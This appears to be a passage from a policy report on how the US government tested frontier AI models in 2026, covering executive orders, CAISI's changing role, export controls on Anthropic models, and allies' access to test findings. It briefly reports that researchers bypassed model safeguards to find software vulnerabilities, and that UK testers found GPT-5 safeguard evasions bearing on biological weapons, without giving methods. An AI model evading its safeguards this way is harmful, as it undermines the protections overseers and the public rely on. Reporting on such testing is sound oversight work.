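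The announcement was online for less than a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that its page showed an error message by Monday 11 May and that the Commerce Department did not immediately explain why. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, later reported that White House officials had ordered the removal. There is no public sign that the agreements themselves ended.

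Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were already at odds over who should test models. It said the administration's plans appeared to favor the intelligence agencies.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. In May he had abandoned a draft that would have given the government 90 days of access to a model before wider release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An early draft would have made the vetting mandatory. The signed order makes it voluntary and shortens the period to 30 days.

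Under section 3 of the White House order, the process has five steps:

1. The Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) write a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and keep it up to date.
2. They set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
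3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the designation.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

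The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. The government must protect the model's confidentiality and the developer's intellectual property while it has access. The order does not define a trusted partner or require one to be American, but a foreign AI institute would be unlike its examples of organisations that should get help with access, which are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

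The order does not name CAISI. Tom's Hardware listed NIST, CAISI's parent agency, among the agencies developing the benchmark, but the order only requires the three departments to consult the commerce secretary through NIST's director. CAISI could therefore advise on the benchmark, but other agencies would control it.

One sentence of the order is also unclear about who controls the results. It provides for a benchmark, a threshold and the sharing of assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. The phrase could mean only the decision that a model is covered, but the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) interprets it as also letting the director decide when to share assessments. On that reading, a civilian researcher, and probably a foreign one, would need the NSA's approval to see a result.

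The benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that gives excellent help with a pathogen but is mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, and a covered model may be no help in building a nuclear weapon. An ally that learned the NSA had designated a particular model would therefore know nothing more about its nuclear or biological risk.

The order also gave foreign institutes a less convenient counterpart, the NSA. CAISI is a civilian body that had run joint tests with UK AISI and worked with the international network. The NSA's closest foreign partners are signals intelligence agencies, and its promise to share under the UKUSA agreement does not cover model tests. UK AISI could ask GCHQ to enquire. An institute outside the Five Eyes would depend on whatever relationship its country's intelligence services have with the NSA.

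### The instruction to stop publishing

The week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models internally and work with other agencies. The paper's sources saw the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted evaluations to give more weight to security. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

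OpenAI argued for keeping CAISI strong, and in its policy blueprint that month it asked for the unit to get more resources and responsibilities. Its position was partly self-interested, since developers already had working relationships with CAISI and did not know how security officials would treat their release dates. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, worried that overzealous testing would slow deployment whoever ran it.

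The halt was partial. The unit's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. NIST has also announced guidance from the unit on responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation. One explanation is that officials objected mainly to public findings about American models, but neither the White House nor CAISI has said so.

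CAISI's published reports were the part of its work that every foreign institute could use, Kenya's as well as Britain's. A partner can still ask privately for an unclassified result, but an official whose superiors have just stopped publication is likely to hesitate to share it, and the recipient may not be free to cite it.

### Whether the June memorandum replaced the 2024 one

Trump signed the national security memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June. It "rescinds and replaces" Biden's 2024 memorandum, so the earlier clauses on nuclear and biological testing no longer apply. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

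The public text of the White House memorandum does not mention nuclear, biological or chemical risk. The memorandum is addressed to officials including the secretaries of energy and homeland security and the heads of the intelligence agencies, but not to the commerce secretary. CAISI lost its role as the main channel for warning developers. It also lost its claim on other agencies' test results, so when a foreign institute asks about one of those tests, CAISI now has no published right to the result.

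Several of the new instructions come close to testing. The Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA had 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with willing companies to protect American AI technology from threats including malicious distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a better one. The partnerships may include "joint AI red-team exercises", shared threat intelligence and help with vetting staff. The exercises could test a model's knowledge of weapons, but they could equally test whether an intruder can steal the model.

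The memorandum also provides for an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress funds it. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence are to submit standard testing methods at appropriate classification levels, and officials may publish some of those methods after a review. A published method could be the memorandum's most useful product for an ally without access to results.

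The text mentions allies mainly as recipients of intelligence about other countries' AI. The director of national intelligence must give priority to analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States, and the secretary of state must write a strategy for sharing the findings with allies "as appropriate". Washington might therefore tell an allied government more about a Chinese model than about an American one, although the ally's citizens may use the American one far more. CAISI's published assessment of GLM-5.2 is consistent with the priority given to foreign AI.

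### Who tests for nuclear and biological risk now

By late 2026, published documents assigned testing unevenly across the three kinds of risk.

| Risk | Classified tests | Unclassified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | The NSA, Treasury and CISA, under Executive Order 14409 | CAISSI (CAISI's new name) |
| Biological and chemical | No agency named | CAISSI |
| Nuclear and radiological | No agency named; almost certainly NNSA if tests continue | No agency named |

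As of late November, NIST's page about CAISSI says the unit leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Nuclear risk is still not on the list. The page also says CAISSI works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on evaluations, so its staff may still take part in classified biological tests, as they apparently did with Claude Opus 4.6.

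NNSA remains the only plausible agency to test AI models for nuclear risk. Its pilot predated the 2024 memorandum, so it never depended on the memorandum for permission to test. The memorandum's deadlines and yearly assessment no longer apply to NNSA, unless the classified annex to NSPM-11 restored them. If Congress passed the July bill from Representatives Jacobs and Maloy, a later president could not end this testing by signing another memorandum.

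Responsibility for biology could change again soon. On 4 October Trump named the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force", headed by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton together with the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon under secretary and the government's personnel chief. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that the force answers to the president and his chief of staff. Its remit includes biosecurity, and it has 120 days to make recommendations, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

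A foreign institute with a nuclear question should therefore still go through its government to the Energy Department, as in 2024. It has no obvious first contact for a classified biological question. It might have to ask Homeland Security, the Energy Department and the Pentagon in turn, and each applies its own disclosure rules.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use led Trump to tell agencies to stop using the company's technology. This could have directly affected nuclear testing, because Anthropic is the company best known for giving NNSA its models. Shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the Pentagon also labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label, and the case was unresolved when Tom's Hardware reported on it in June.

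The dispute seems to have affected CAISI too. In April, days after the unit's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, started the job, the White House asked him to resign. Some officials told the Journal that the dispute was the reason.

NSPM-11 then turned the Pentagon's complaint into a general rule, without naming Anthropic. Under the memorandum, no company may have the power to disable, degrade or block an AI system on which the military depends. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year, and the memorandum mentions "test and evaluation arrangements" and the sharing of threat intelligence as possible grounds.

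It is unknown whether the dispute interrupted NNSA's testing, because NNSA has confirmed only the Energy Department's contract review. The waiver suggests that the White House distinguished between relying on a company's model and examining it for danger, and an agency that distrusts a supplier has, if anything, more reason to test its products. But NNSA probably needs the company's help to put a current model on a classified system, and a contract review could have delayed that for months without anyone announcing it.

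Anthropic was among the companies that discussed the new testing framework with the White House in August, so relations had not broken down completely. UK AISI has its own agreement with Anthropic and does not need US consent to keep testing Claude for biological or cyber risk.

### A framework that allies cannot read

Under the order, agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the voluntary framework. On 4 August White House staff discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), but the administration does not plan to publish it. The public and much of the industry do not know which models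 it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are.

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". If the framework is unclassified, the government could share it with an ally without clearances or a security agreement. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that US allies outside the process were among those left guessing. In this case a policy choice is keeping them out, so an allied embassy might have more success asking for the framework than for a classified finding.

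The White House excluded open-weight models from the voluntary testing while Cairncross was promoting American open models abroad, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so testing before release matters more for these models than for closed ones. Foreign institutes can test an open-weight model themselves, but only after it has been released to everyone.

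On 27 August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director had declined to say which companies were taking part. An allied institute therefore should not be reassured when a new American model appears without any mention of a government review, because it cannot tell whether the model fell below the threshold, the developer declined to take part, or the NSA tested it and did not disclose the test.

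### A new name and an informal line to the White House

In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). This is probably why the Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name was in use by early November, and NIST's page describes much the same work as before.

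A change in the unit's reporting line may prove more important. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cites two anonymous former officials who said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the unit. CAISSI also had no permanent head. Its director had left in April, the successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

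Critics fear that political officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that the connection could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, which the small unit needs. Both could happen, and CAISI might publish less even with more money.

An informal reporting line does not change CAISSI's legal authority to share unclassified results, but a scientist there may now wait for White House approval before answering a colleague in London or Ottawa. CAISSI has another reason for caution, because one of its stated tasks is to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It is therefore likely to be more reluctant to share results with the EU's AI Office, which regulates American developers, than with UK AISI, which tests models by voluntary agreement.

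### The arguments over secrecy and control

The administration has said little in public to justify the new arrangements, beyond a spokeswoman's statement that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. There is still a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. A cyber test may consist of real software vulnerabilities, which attackers could exploit if the tasks leaked. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware. An agency that announced such an ability before the flaws were fixed would alert criminals to the model. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also train a model to score just below it.

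There is also an argument for putting the NSA in charge. The agency knows how hostile states break into computers, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the order's treatment of frontier models with that of sensors, lasers and other goods with both civilian and military uses. Early review could reveal a dangerous capability before release. The same paper identifies a risk that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

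*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects mainly that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

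The centres would be independent of the companies but much less independent of the government, because the Pentagon already pays them and they work with the agencies whose judgments they would check. They would still probably find technical errors. The proposal to publish criteria is easier to accept, since a list of qualifications for early access contains nothing about how to attack a computer. Allied institutes could also use the list to see whether they could apply.

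Developers and their supporters object more to the order's practical effect. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, argued in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that a company cannot see or contest the benchmark that labels its model: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order rules out licensing, so the label does not legally stop a release, but it could still drive customers away. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in a law firm's guide, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to other developers' models. Companies that join may need staff with security clearances, which will be much harder for a small company to arrange than for Google or Microsoft.

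The objections in Congress are partly about process. The letter on Senator Budd's website notes that the reported halt to CAISI's publications came soon after the order. According to the Associated Press, Congress started asking in August why the reports had stopped. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers also attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy that month. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order neither defines a covered model nor provides new money, and that testing will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. It suggested that Congress consider whether to require some pre-release testing.

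## June to December 2026: allies lose model access and turn to Five Eyes channels

An ally that cannot see American findings can still test a model itself if the developer supplies it. The US government interrupted that supply on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

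### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use three days before the letter, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, and offered Mythos 5 to far fewer customers. Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, according to Riehl's *Canadians can once again access Anthropic's Fable after US lifts ban* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

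National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Lutnick relied on export law rather than the secrecy rules that govern test findings, so an ally's clearances and security agreements made no difference. He also took a new view of what counts as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls, and a bill to let it control such use was still before Congress.

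On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 rule, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide, but Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to some US organisations. A commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), criticised the administration's approach as volatile and harmful to global safety and governance.

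BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reported that Canada's government had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version, early in June through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The order came little more than a week later, and when it ended Riehl could not establish whether Canadian organisations had regained access to Mythos. Legion, a legal software company, sued the US government on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access, according to SC Media UK. Prime Minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but told reporters on his way to the G7 summit, "It is never a good idea to have one option," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada’s Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence* (2026).

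The letter's wording also covered UK AISI's staff. CEPA notes that in April UK AISI had been the only non-American body to receive Mythos Preview for a safety assessment. It is unclear whether the institute was testing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 when Anthropic switched them off.

### "Trusted partners" at the G7

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still unavailable. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that could give countries or companies outside the United States a way around the restrictions, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The partners would use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that European access to the best models was in both sides' interest.

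The scheme was still under discussion when the summit ended. In their joint statement, the leaders pledged closer coordination on AI and gave officials a different task, assessing how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Lutnick's exemption used the same phrase nine days later, but the recipients Anthropic announced were American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure.

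Even if the scheme worked, it would give allies a model to use but not the American assessment of it. A power company looking for flaws in its own software needs a model that works well, and the company can accept the developer's safeguards. An AI institute testing for biological risk often needs a version without those safeguards, and it may also want to know what US agencies have already found. The scheme the leaders discussed was about cyber defence and would not obviously have met either of the institute's needs.

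### The Five Eyes statement and communiqué

On 22 June, with the order still in force, the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cyber security agencies issued a joint warning, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected frontier models to transform attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They gave company boards familiar advice: install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access to critical ones and rehearse for a breach.

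Six officials signed, two of them American. Five work in signals intelligence organisations, the agencies that have exchanged secrets since the UKUSA agreement. The sixth ran CISA, the US civilian cyber agency. No AI institute signed. The officials described their cyber partnership as "deep and transparent" but did not promise to share the results of model tests, and did not mention nuclear or biological risk.

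The five countries' home affairs and security ministers went a little further in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. According to their communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they discussed the characteristics of an AI model that "may require additional government scrutiny". They also shared lessons from national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency.

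The ministers did not publish the characteristics or claim to have agreed on any. A common list would still be valuable, because if the five governments treated the same test result as a reason for concern, an American finding that a model was above the threshold would mean the same thing in Ottawa and Canberra.

The ministers used the stronger word "committed" for working with industry, including "enabling timely access to frontier models" for secure innovation and cyber security. In the section on terrorism they warned that extremists could use AI to plan attacks, but they did not mention nuclear or biological weapons. The meeting could still matter for biology because the US member of this group is normally the secretary of homeland security, whose department was to help plan classified biological tests under the 2024 memorandum.

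### The White House asks developers to make Britain wait

About a month after the Sydney meeting, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the office of the national cyber director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior official said that the administration wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

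UK AISI's agreements with developers do not need American approval, but a developer can still choose to do what Washington asks. Anthropic did not give the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to some US organisations. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

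The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but did not have the newest model, Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Britain's Five Eyes membership gave it no visible advantage over the EU in getting access to 5.1.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). While the request applied, UK AISI could not test the affected models before their release and had no right to see what the American testers found.

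### What the UK–Canada clause promises

Two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security during a visit to London by Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. Most of the text builds on a May 2024 agreement between the two countries' AI institutes, but it adds a promise that the two governments "will enhance" the way they share information, partly by using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", so that they can work together more closely on AI security. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) contain the same wording.

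"Will enhance" is a firmer commitment than the language about staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which the governments are only "exploring". But they set no deadline and did not say what either side must send. Because the text says "appropriate", officials can decide each time whether a Five Eyes channel is suitable. "Sensitive" is not a classification level, so it could cover a Top Secret intercept or a developer's confidential data.

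"Reporting" is also ambiguous. Intelligence agencies use the word for the reports they write from their sources, which here might describe a hostile group's use of a chatbot. It could equally mean reports of security incidents at AI companies, or a tester's account of what a model can do. The two governments covered testing separately, promising regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and did not mention Five Eyes there. The most likely reading is that the institutes will keep discussing most of their work openly and will use Five Eyes systems for anything too sensitive for an ordinary meeting.

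The governments did not name the bodies that would carry the reports. Five Eyes is a partnership without an institution of its own, so a "channel" has to be a link between particular agencies. There are several candidates:

- The signals intelligence agencies, GCHQ and Canada's Communications Security Establishment, have the longest-established links and the strictest controls.
- The national cyber security centres, which belong to those agencies, both signed the June statement. The Canadian centre has also used Mythos Preview.
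- Defence laboratories already exchange work on biological protection through the Technical Cooperation Program, and could judge a finding about a pathogen.
- The home affairs ministries meet through the Five Country Ministerial and deal with terrorism.

The choice of channel would affect who in Ottawa learned of a finding. Suppose UK AISI wrote a Secret report about a model's help with a pathogen and sent it through the cyber centres. Canada's centre would be poorly equipped to assess the report and would have to work out who else needed it. If the report went through defence scientists instead, they would understand it but might not think to tell Canada's AI institute unless Britain had named the institute as a recipient.

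UK AISI produces findings worth sharing with allies. CEPA reports that the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. CEPA's wording probably overstates what a user could have achieved, since evading a model's safeguards is only one step towards a weapon. Even so, a Canadian institute testing the same model would have wanted to know how the British got past the safeguards. Britain is the originator of such findings, so it can decide for itself to share them, subject to its contract with the developer.

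### Whether an American finding could use the channel

The clause in the UK–Canada partnership does not widen the group that may read an American report. The United States is not a party to the partnership, so originator control still stops Britain from forwarding an American secret without US consent. If US officials had released a biological report to all five countries, Canada could already get it from Washington. The British link would then mainly offer a quicker route, or let UK AISI explain the result to Canadian colleagues who tested the same model.

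Britain would also need consent to share its own test results if they revealed American intelligence. Testers could keep American material out of some question sets so that Britain could share those results on its own authority. Writing two versions takes more work, and the version without American material may be less realistic.

The route can't be used for nuclear weapon design data, because US law bars Canada from receiving them. The same bar would apply to a British conclusion drawn from an American transcript if the conclusion revealed what was in the transcript.

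A standing American permission to share test results would achieve much more than the clause. For example, the Department of Homeland Security could decide in advance that its summaries of biological tests may go to named AI institutes in all five countries. Neither the June statement nor the August communiqué includes such a permission.

The June, August and October texts also do not record any US nuclear or biological finding reaching an ally. This is weak evidence that none has, because recipients of secrets normally promise not to acknowledge having them. But a Canadian or Australian institute asking for such a finding has no public precedent to cite.

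### Allies outside the Five Eyes

On 15 November, a month after the London announcement, the United States formed another group with different members by signing the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to protect AI supply chains. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) lists the signatories, who include India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The table shows how differently the 2026 arrangements treated governments with an interest in model testing.

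| | G7 | Five Eyes | San Francisco Declaration | Founder of the AI institutes' network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Did not sign on 15 November | Yes |
| Australia | No | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| New Zealand | No | Yes | Did not sign on 15 November | No |
| Japan | Yes | No | Signed | Yes |
| South Korea | No | No | Signed | Yes |
| Singapore | No | No | Signed | Yes |
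| EU | Takes part | No | Commission expected to sign later | Yes |
| Kenya | No | No | Did not sign on 15 November | Yes |

Britain is the only one that belongs to all four. Japan, South Korea and Singapore each have a security agreement with Washington and have now joined an American initiative on AI, so they have more to build on than in 2024. One of the five working groups the signatories proposed would cover AI security and resilience, according to IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026). That group might become a place to raise test findings. But the declaration is mainly about keeping chips, materials and know-how from hostile states and protecting infrastructure such as ports, and the press accounts do not mention model testing.

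The EU has its own security agreement with the United States and, through ENISA, some experience of testing a restricted American model. That experience concerns cyber security, so it helps the AI Office little in assessing biological risk. Kenya joined none of the new arrangements and still depends on what the network's other members choose to share and on what developers and institutes publish.

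### Norway and NATO

Britain also made an arrangement with Norway, a NATO ally outside the Five Eyes. On 12 November ministers from the two countries agreed to explore closer work between UK AISI and AI Norway, including sharing good practice in testing and exchanging knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* assigns cyber security work to the two countries' cyber agencies, NCSC and NSM, whereas the Canadian statement names no channel for it. The Norwegian statement does not mention sensitive reporting or classified information, so any secrets Britain shared with Norway would depend on older security agreements.

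In 2026, OpenAI announced at a NATO conference in Izmir, Turkey, that it was giving the alliance's main institutions access to advanced cyber defence models through the NATO Communications and Information Agency. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*, NATO staff use them for work such as reviewing software and investigating suspicious activity. The agency can learn a good deal about the models' usefulness from this access, but not what US agencies have found in classified tests.

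### Arguments over an inner circle

Supporters of a closer Five Eyes arrangement want it to cover AI models as well as secrets. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, said after the November elections that Australia should have priority access to the most capable American AI tools. She thought the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from its Five Eyes partners, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, which reposted an Australian newspaper's story. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, welcomed her comments but understood why American companies and officials are careful about who gets such powerful tools.

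The practical case for sharing classified findings through Five Eyes channels is strong. The five governments already have cleared staff, secure networks and long experience of handling one another's secrets, so they could start sharing without negotiating new agreements. Leaks and loss of developers' trust are also less of a worry in a smaller group than in the full network. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, told CEPA that the institute's partnership with the US government is "very robust" and rests on Britain's place in the Five Eyes.

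But the Five Eyes grew out of wartime signals intelligence, and its membership is a poor guide to which countries can test AI or need a warning. New Zealand is a member, but Singapore, which has led joint tests of AI agents, is not. An outbreak caused with a chatbot's help could begin in Nairobi or Seoul as easily as in Sydney. Bradley himself can imagine governments sharing warnings about catastrophic risks with China, such as one about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

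Exclusion could also push other governments towards rival testing systems. CEPA warns that companies may face a patchwork of overlapping tests if every country writes its own standards. A government that expects to hear nothing useful from Washington or London has more reason to demand its own test before a model goes on sale, and less reason to accept American or British tests.

The events of 2026 also weaken the claim that an inner circle protects its members. The June order barred Australians and Canadians along with everyone else, and in September the White House asked developers to hold models back from Britain, the closest US partner in both intelligence and testing. Canada has responded by also working with other groups. Solomon convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on AI safety in September, and three days later, at the United Nations, Carney signed an international call for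 control of frontier models.

Sharing classified findings among a few governments need not split the wider network, because the network never had a way to share them. The risk is that officials will start using the restricted channel for ordinary work because it is convenient. Singapore, Japan and Kenya would lose information they can now receive without clearance if UK AISI began sending its evaluation methods and unclassified results only to Five Eyes partners.
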